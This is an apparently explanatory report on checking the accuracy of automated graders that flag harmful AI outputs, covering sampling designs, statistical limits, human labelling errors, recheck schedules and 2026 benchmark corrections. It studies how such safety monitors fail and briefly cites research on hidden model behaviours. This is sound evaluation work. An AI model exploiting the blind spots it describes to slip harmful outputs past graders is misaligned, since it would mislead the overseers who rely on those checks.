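Suppose the grader flags 240 of 10,000 outputs, and people read all 240. They should find about 41 harmful outputs and 199 harmless ones that the grader flagged by mistake. Reading these 240 gives almost as precise a figure for specificity as reading all 10,000, because the grader passed the other 9,760 and nearly all of them are harmless. Even if 100 of those were harmful, specificity would change by only 0.02 percentage points.

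Harmful outputs that the grader missed are much harder to find. Suppose people read 500 randomly chosen outputs from the 9,760 that the grader passed, and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, at most about 59 of the passed outputs (0.6%) are harmful. Adding the 41 harmful outputs that people found among the flagged ones gives at most about 100 in 10,000, which just meets the promise. The whole check takes 740 labels instead of 1,600, and a system with a harm rate of 0.45% would be about equally likely to pass either check.

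Even if people found no harmful outputs among the 500 passed outputs they read, sensitivity could still be anywhere from about 0.41 to 1. If they found one, it would represent about 20 in the full set, because they read only one in every 19.5 passed outputs. The estimate of sensitivity would then drop from 1 to 0.68. Scaling up counts in this way, called weighting, is necessary whenever testers sample some groups more heavily than others. Without it, harmful outputs would appear to make up 41 of 740, or 5.5%.

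In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the researchers divided responses by experimental setting, method and the judge's verdict, took a fixed number from each group, and used weights to correct for the oversampling. Raters never saw the judge's verdict, a sensible precaution because people who know that a grader flagged an output may be more inclined to agree. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, by contrast, the human reviewers could see the scanners' reports, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were.

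Testers can also sample items in proportion to the grader's score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, 0.5% of items broke a policy, and the scores averaged 0.8 for those items and 0.2 for the rest. Sampling by score would raise the share of violations in the sample to about 2%. The risk is that a harmful output gets a score close to zero. Testers would rarely pick it, and if they did, its weight would be so large that it could dominate the estimate.

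*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends assigning more human labels to the types of item for which the model's ratings predict human ratings poorly. Testers need earlier human labels to identify those types, because asking the grader which items are hard isn't reliable. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated almost every item as easy, and these difficulty ratings were only weakly related to the models' mistakes.

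A design that relies on a judge's stated probabilities should check them against the labels as they come in. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) tested its method with judges whose probabilities were wrong. The method needed almost twice as many labels when it did not re-estimate the probabilities along the way.

### The most that a grader can save

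Prediction-powered inference, which adjusts a human estimate using the grader's verdicts on a larger set, also promises to save labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how much. With unlimited grader verdicts, the human labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their actual number, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. No unbiased method can beat this if it uses only the verdicts and the labels and samples outputs uniformly.

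Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the grader is right at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds. The grader then can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose 1% of outputs are harmful, and the grader flags all of them and an equal number of harmless ones. Then ρ² is 0.495, and 100 human labels used with the grader give as precise an estimate as 198 without it.

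A grader with 98% accuracy is worse than the model it grades if the model behaves safely 99.55% of the time, because the grader is wrong on 2% of outputs and the model causes harm on 0.45%. At this harm rate, the usual grader's ρ² is 0.15, so 100 labels with the grader give about the same precision as 118 without it. For 100 labels to give the precision of 1,000, a grader would have to make mistakes at most a fifth as often as the model causes harm, or on fewer than one in every thousand outputs.

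Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbot answers. The possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain somewhat, and to slightly above two for one model only a little weaker than the judge.

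The limit is a mathematical result, so it doesn't depend on the age of the models in these experiments, which date from 2024 and earlier. Better graders can avoid it only by making fewer mistakes than the tested model, which becomes harder as harmful outputs become rarer. The proof assumes uniform sampling, so sampling outputs by the grader's verdict can save more labels. This method is how 740 labels could replace 1,600 in the earlier example.

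Following this reasoning, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition, and either dropping the judge's data or improving the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. The usual grader would fall below that threshold. Thirty labels are also far too few when harm is rare. At a harm rate of 0.45%, 30 random outputs have only a 13% chance of including a harmful one.

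### Using old labels at a discount

After a small change to the tested model, the old labels may still be partly informative. Testers can count each one as a fraction of a new label instead of keeping or discarding them all. Statisticians call this a power prior.

Suppose the grader caught 90 of 100 harmful outputs from the old model and 32 of 40 from the new one. If each old label counts as a quarter of a new one, the 100 old labels carry the weight of 25 new ones, and the estimated sensitivity is (22.5 + 32)/(25 + 40), or 0.84.

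Including the old labels, even at a discount, biases the estimate towards the old result. If the new model has lowered sensitivity to 0.80, the discounted estimate will be almost four points too high on average. To work out how large the discount should be, the team would need the new labels it hoped to avoid buying. It should therefore choose the discount before seeing the new results, and also report the estimate without the old labels. Even a small bias is dangerous for specificity, where half a point can decide whether the promise holds.

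Bayesian models can combine more kinds of evidence. In *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) used one to pool a few human labels with many automated ones for systems that search documents before answering. They also found that labelling whether the search had found the right documents was more useful for judging whether a system had behaved properly than labelling whether its answer was correct.

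### Several outputs from the same prompt

All the counts so far assume that the outputs are independent, as do the formulas of Choi and colleagues and Mohl and colleagues. Safety tests often break this assumption by collecting several outputs for each prompt. Outputs from the same prompt tend to be similar, so a grader that misses one will probably miss others.

Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of outputs per prompt and r is the correlation between the grader's mistakes on them. With five harmful outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. A sample of 139 harmful outputs then gives as much information as 46 independent ones, and the team needs 417 to get the original precision. Labelling one output from each of 139 prompts would avoid the problem, if that many prompts produce harmful outputs.

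Testers can allow for this by calculating intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and measures how much the result varies. Fiedler advises resampling the unit that matches the design of the test. Here that means drawing whole prompts with all their outputs, since drawing single outputs would give intervals that are too narrow. Running the grader several times on the same output doesn't help much, because it will often repeat its mistake.

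### Mistakes in the human labels

Human labels contain errors too, and when harmful outputs are rare, even a very low error rate can make a large share of the "harmful" labels wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful. People recognise 95 of them but also label 50 of the 9,900 harmless outputs as harmful, an error rate of about 0.5%. About a third of the 145 outputs they label as harmful are then harmless.

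If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the human labellers' mistakes, it flags about 86 of the 95 truly harmful outputs and one of the 50 others, so its measured sensitivity is 0.60 although its true sensitivity is still 0.90. Measured specificity barely changes. The team might spend weeks looking for a fault in a grader that works as well as before. If the labellers and the grader instead make the same mistakes, for example because both react to alarming words, the grader will look better than it is. Labelling more outputs in the same way doesn't fix either problem.

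The remedy that takes the least work is for a second person to reread the 145 outputs labelled harmful instead of all 10,000. That removes most of the false positives but doesn't recover the five harmful outputs that people missed. Experts could also reread a sample of the outputs labelled harmless to estimate how many harmful ones people miss.

If testers know how often people make each kind of mistake, they can correct human labels with the same formula they use for a grader. Choi and colleagues show that this correction raises the variance by a factor of about 1/Δ², where Δ is the share of harmful outputs that people label harmful minus the share of harmless outputs that they label harmful. In the example, Δ is 0.945, so the team needs about 12% more labels. If the labellers recognise only 80% of harmful outputs and mislabel 5% of harmless ones, the team needs 78% more. If nobody knows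 how reliable the labellers are, one label per output generally can't establish the true rate, however many outputs people read.

Having several people vote on each output helps less than it might seem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people answer "negative" more often when positive cases are rare, and so miss more of them. Labellers who all see the same mostly harmless outputs can all develop this bias, in which case voting does not correct it. The paper studies whether organisations can counter the bias by including more positive cases in the practice items on which labellers get feedback, while leaving the real items unchanged.

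Replacing the labellers with a panel of language models would probably make the shortage of harmful cases worse. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of a grammar benchmark in which 5.5% of the items were faulty. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of items, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty items, while a single person found 47%.

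## How often to check, and what to do when a check fails

Triggers work only if somebody notices the change. An unannounced grader update, a new jailbreak shared among users or a slow shift in how labellers interpret the rule may not appear in any log, so testers also need scheduled checks.

Rerunning the grader on the stored labelled set is cheap enough to do every week, but it detects only changes to the grader. People have to read outputs to catch new attacks or shifting standards. Fresh labels cost the most, so deciding how often to collect them matters most.

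### Counting months, outputs or past passes

Laboratories face the same question with scales and thermometers. The usual reference is ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022), from an international association of laboratory accreditors and the intergovernmental body for legal rules on measurement. Its methods include these:

- *Staircase:* the laboratory sets an interval in months, lengthens it when the instrument passes comfortably and shortens it when the instrument fails.
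- *Control chart:* the laboratory plots each calibration result, estimates how fast the instrument drifts, and recalibrates before the drift is likely to cross a limit.
- *In-use time:* the laboratory counts hours of use instead of months.
- *In-service checking:* staff quickly check the most critical features between full calibrations, and recalibrate fully if a quick check fails.

The simplest approach is to re-measure at fixed calendar intervals. AASHTO re:source, a programme that assesses American construction-materials laboratories, notes that such intervals are easy to schedule and require little expertise, but that faulty equipment may stay in use until the next check. Calendar intervals suit hosted graders quite well, because a provider can update a model at any time, whether or not the testers are using it.

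A team can schedule checks by the number of outputs graded, because the more a grader is used, the more results depend on it. Use doesn't make a grader less accurate, as it does a thermocouple, a temperature sensor that degrades in extreme heat. A team that checks after every 100,000 outputs would check every two months if it graded 50,000 a month, and about once a week if it graded 400,000 a month before a release.

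US cytology laboratories, which examine cells for signs of cancer, base their rechecks on volume. According to the eCFR, they must re-examine at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that staff read as negative before reporting those cases. The 10% must include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at higher risk. If testers reread a random 10% of the 9,712 outputs that the usual grader passes, they will find at least one of its 10 missed harmful outputs about 65% of the time. Adding outputs from the riskiest prompts should improve those odds.

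Past results are less useful for graders than for instruments. An instrument often drifts slowly, so a control chart can show where it is heading. A silent update changes a grader in one step, and earlier results can't help predict it. Passing every check for a long time is also limited evidence of stability. Even if the checks were perfect, twelve months without a detected change would show only, with 95% confidence, that hidden changes happen no more than about once every four months on average.

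A new grader has no history of accuracy checks. NIST's *GMP 11* (2019), guidance from the US standards institute, lists calibration history among the prerequisites for setting intervals. AASHTO re:source advises starting with a short interval, partly because frequent early checks produce that history sooner. Testers should return to the short starting interval when the tested system gets a new base model, because the earlier checks used text from the old one.

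A workable rule is for the team to set a maximum number of months and a maximum number of outputs between checks, run a check when it reaches either limit, and lower both limits after a failure.

### A simple formula for the interval

A team can choose how many months to leave between checks by weighing the cost of checking against the harm of relying on invalid evidence. If it checks every T months and each check costs C, checking costs C/T a month.

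Suppose also that hidden changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and that each month of invalid evidence costs h. A change is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, T/2. The expected cost of invalid evidence is λhT/2 a month. Together, the two costs come to

cost per month = C/T + λhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest when they are equal, which gives

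T = √(2C/(λh))

For example, a check that uses 1,500 labels at $4 each costs $6,000. If hidden changes occur once every four months (λ = 0.25) and a month of invalid evidence costs $20,000, the best interval between checks is √(12,000/5,000), or about 1.5 months. The total cost is then about $7,700 a month.

This calculation assumes that every check detects every change. At a harm rate of 1%, a sample of 1,500 outputs contains about 1,485 harmless ones, which gives roughly 80% power to detect a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. The next check will therefore miss about one in five changes of this size, and several checks in a row will miss some of them. The average delay before detection rises from 0.5T to 0.75T, and the best interval shortens to √(6,000/3,750), or about 1.3 months. The sample contains only about 15 harmful outputs, so a loss of sensitivity could go unnoticed for much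 longer.

A check with half as many labels would cost $3,000 and have about 60% power. The best interval would then be about three weeks, and the total cost would fall by about $1,100 a month. However, the formula leaves out false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would expect one false alarm about every 14 months instead of every two years. If investigating a false alarm means buying several thousand labels, much of the saving disappears.

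The formula also counts each hidden change separately. When a second change arrives after the first has already made the evidence invalid, the formula counts the same month twice. Correcting this would lengthen the 1.5-month interval to about 1.8 months.

If hidden changes are frequent enough, no schedule of checks is worth its cost. A new accuracy figure lasts 1/λ months on average before a hidden change invalidates it, so it is worth about h/λ. In the example, that is $80,000, far more than the $6,000 cost of a check. With more than about 3.3 hidden changes a month, the figure would be worth less than the check. The team should then stop making a standing claim about the harm rate and have people label outputs directly whenever it needs to know the rate.

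### When the inputs are guesses

A team usually knows what a check costs. It seldom knows λ, because it can't see hidden changes happen, or h, because the cost of invalid evidence isn't billed. The team can estimate h roughly from the decision at stake. If an outdated accuracy figure has a 10% chance of hiding a breach that would cost the company $200,000 a month, h is $20,000 a month.

The table shows the best interval in months for a $6,000 check that always works:

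| Hidden changes | h = $5,000 | h = $20,000 | h = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| One every four months | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| One a month | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The answers range from ten days to more than five months, so the formula can't justify a precise schedule. The square root does reduce the effect of errors in the inputs. If the true λ is four times the team's guess, the team will check half as often as it should, but its total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. If the true λ is ten times the guess, the extra cost is about 74%.

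Severe harms require much shorter intervals. If a month of invalid evidence about weapon designs costs $10 million, the formula gives an interval of about two days, which in practice means labelling some outputs continuously. A team might reasonably object to pricing such harm. It could instead decide the longest time it would accept relying on a wrong figure, and set the interval from that.

The same formula can set the schedule for rerunning the stored set. If a rerun costs $50 in computing time, the grader changes silently about once every ten months, and h is $20,000, the team should rerun the stored set about once a week. This is far more often than US laboratories check their instruments' calibration (every six months), mainly because a rerun costs so little.

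### False alarms from repeated tests

If a team runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level and the grader's accuracy doesn't change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A team that fully investigates each alarm will waste money, and a team that has seen several false alarms may ignore a real one.

The problem is worse with a non-inferiority test, which might pass a good grader only 80% of the time. At that rate, a good grader that never changed would have a 93% chance of failing at least one of twelve checks. Failing this test may mean only that the sample was too small, so the usual response should be to collect more labels.

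One remedy is to divide the allowed false alarm rate among the checks. With twelve checks and a total allowance of 5%, each check can have a false alarm rate of about 0.42%. This makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,400 harmless outputs per check, the power to detect a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 drops from 80% to about 51%. Restoring it to 80% takes about 2,600 harmless outputs per check.

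The shares don't have to be equal. A team with four releases a year could allow 1% for the check before each release and 0.125% for each of the other eight, which again adds up to 5%. It has to fix the shares beforehand, or it could give a small share to a check whose result it already knows and dislikes. Statisticians call this alpha spending and developed it for drug trials, where researchers look at the results several times before a trial ends.

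In drug trials, researchers usually pool all the data collected so far each time they check the results. Testers who did the same would dilute a recent change. If specificity was 0.98 for eleven months and 0.97 in the twelfth, the average over the year is 0.979, so the drop is easy to miss.

The other remedy is a test that stays valid however often testers look and whenever they stop. Li's method for deciding whether a grader or a system had changed uses a running total with this property. A simpler version can watch for a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97:

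1. The total starts at 1.
2. Each time people label an output harmless, the testers look up the grader's verdict on it. If the grader passed the output, they multiply the total by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If it flagged the output, they multiply by 0.03/0.02, or 1.5.
3. They raise the alarm if the total reaches 20.

Each multiplier is the probability of the verdict at a specificity of 0.97 divided by its probability at 0.98. As in Li's method, if the grader hasn't changed, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 and setting off the alarm, so testers can keep checking it without raising the false alarm rate above 5%. If specificity has already fallen to 0.97 when the total starts, the alarm comes after about 1,400 harmless outputs on average, which is close to the size of the ordinary monthly sample.

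But this test is slow to detect a drop in specificity after a long good record. While specificity stays at 0.98, the total tends to shrink, and after six months at 1,500 labels a month it will typically be below a ten-millionth. If specificity then fell to 0.97, the total would take about another six months to reach 20. The testers can avoid this delay by starting a new total each month while keeping the old ones running. With twelve totals, the threshold for each must rise from 20 to 240 to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. A total started after the drop to 0.97 would reach 240 in under two months on average.

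These totals detect only a fall in specificity. A rise can also break a safety promise, so the testers need separate totals for rises and must split the allowance between rises and falls.

### Which results a failed check puts in doubt

When a check fails, the testers should confirm the failure on a second sample. They should pool the two samples or combine them by a rule set beforehand. If they retest until the grader passes, they will keep bad graders. For a check with 80% power, accepting a pass on any of three tries raises the chance of missing a real fault from 20% to 49%.

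A confirmed failure also affects results that the team has already reported. Under 42 CFR 493.1282, when control or calibration materials fail, a US laboratory must evaluate all patient results from the failed run and "since the last acceptable test run" to see whether the fault affected them. It must then take whatever corrective action accurate reporting requires, though it doesn't have to repeat or withdraw every result.

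Testers can adopt this rule, but they should look back further than the last check the grader passed. If each check has an 80% chance of detecting a change, a fifth of the changes that testers eventually detect will have happened before that check. Looking back two intervals instead of one would cover 96% of the detected changes.

A team can use saved verdicts to help date a change in the grader without new labels. The team reruns the current grader on archived outputs from each week and compares its verdicts with those saved at the time. If the grader changed in mid-April, the two sets of verdicts will differ more often before then and match afterward, apart from ordinary variation between runs. This doesn't work if the tested system changed instead of the grader. People then have to label samples from each period, which can take thousands of labels each time.

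The cytology rules also require that when a patient's slide shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory review that patient's normal or negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them. If it finds a significant discrepancy that will affect the patient's current care, it must tell the doctor and issue an amended report. Similarly, if a dangerous output reaches a user, testers could reread earlier outputs from similar prompts that the grader passed. If the harm rate they reported was wrong, they should tell whoever relied on it.

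### Repairing, bounding or withdrawing a harm rate

If the team saved the outputs, it can grade them again after a check fails, using either the previous version of the grader or a new one whose accuracy people have measured on that kind of output. It can then recalculate the harm rate. This is the most complete repair and may need few new labels.

If the team has no better grader but knows the true error rates for the affected period, it can redo the correction with those rates and restate the figure. Suppose a check showed that specificity was 0.985 for the developer who promised a harm rate of at most 1%. Its reported rate would rise from 0.45% to 1.02%. The developer should publish both figures, the dates affected, the cause and a statement that it broke its promise. US cytology laboratories similarly have to give the reason for a correction in the corrected report.

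Often the team knows only a range for each error rate. It can then report the worst case. At a given flagged rate, the corrected harm rate is highest when specificity is as high as it could be and sensitivity as low as it could be. Suppose specificity was between 0.975 and 0.99, and sensitivity between 0.80 and 0.95. With the developer's flagged rate of 2.4%, the worst case is

(0.024 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.80 − 1) = 1.8%

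before adding any margin for sampling error. The promise of 1% no longer has support, but a promise of 2% might. If nobody knew anything about specificity, the team could assume that every flag was correct, which gives 0.024/0.80, or 3%. Without a lower limit on sensitivity, though, there is no useful bound. A grader that caught only 2.4% of harmful outputs could flag 2.4% of outputs even if every one was harmful.

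If the bound is too high, the team can narrow the claim, for example to English prompts if the fault affects only other languages. It should choose the limits based on what changed, because a team that searches for the group of outputs with the best result will probably find one that looks good by chance.

The last option is to suspend the claim and say that there is currently no valid harm rate. The product may stay in use meanwhile under temporary controls, such as those US regulators once expected when banks used a model before finishing its validation. Suspending the claim also makes sense during an investigation, because readers will otherwise keep quoting the old figure.

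### Three corrections from 2026

In 2026, several AI evaluators corrected published results or withdrew support for a benchmark. All the faults involved tools for measuring AI systems, though none was in a language-model grader of harmful outputs.

METR's error was in its statistics. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) at which the model should succeed half the time. To do this, it runs the model on about 230 tasks, marks each attempt pass or fail, and fits a curve relating success to task length. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitting method penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. When METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, its estimates for recent models fell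 by up to 20%.

METR could refit the curves to results it already had because the pass and fail marks were not the problem. Its page of published figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the correction in a dated log of updates. The error needed correcting because it consistently made the strongest models look more capable than they were, even though a 20% cut is small compared with the margin of error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. METR also found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

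The research organisation Epoch AI had faults in the test itself, its FrontierMath benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate that 7% of problems had fatal ambiguities in the question or errors in the answer key or the checking program. An error in the answer key is like a wrong reference label, and a faulty checking program is a faulty grader.

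On 11 May 2026, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores after people had checked them, and released a corrected set a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That is about six times the earlier figure. The old version remains available, so outsiders can compare the two.

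Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI also tested some earlier models on the new set. Without those scores, a reader might have mistaken the effect of the corrections for progress between models. Conclusions drawn from the old scores may also need revising. Epoch AI had used them to estimate that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, and faulty problems may have made that limit too low.

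OpenAI's two audits came closest to finding grader errors, although the graders were ordinary software tests. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix faults in real programs and runs tests to decide whether the fix works. Scores had risen by only six points in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark was responsible. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Many tests rejected correct solutions because they required a detail, such as a particular function name, that was missing from the problem description.

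The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. Choosing problems this way also made the audit likely to miss tests that were too lenient, since a model would usually pass those. Safety testers who reread only the outputs their grader flagged would similarly miss outputs it should have flagged but didn't.

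OpenAI also found that every model it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated process flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated process.

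In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro mainly because models seemed less likely to have seen its answers, though it noted that the benchmark was imperfect. It later retracted the recommendation. A safety team that suspends a faulty grader could make a similar mistake if it adopts a replacement that avoids the known fault before measuring the replacement's own error rates.
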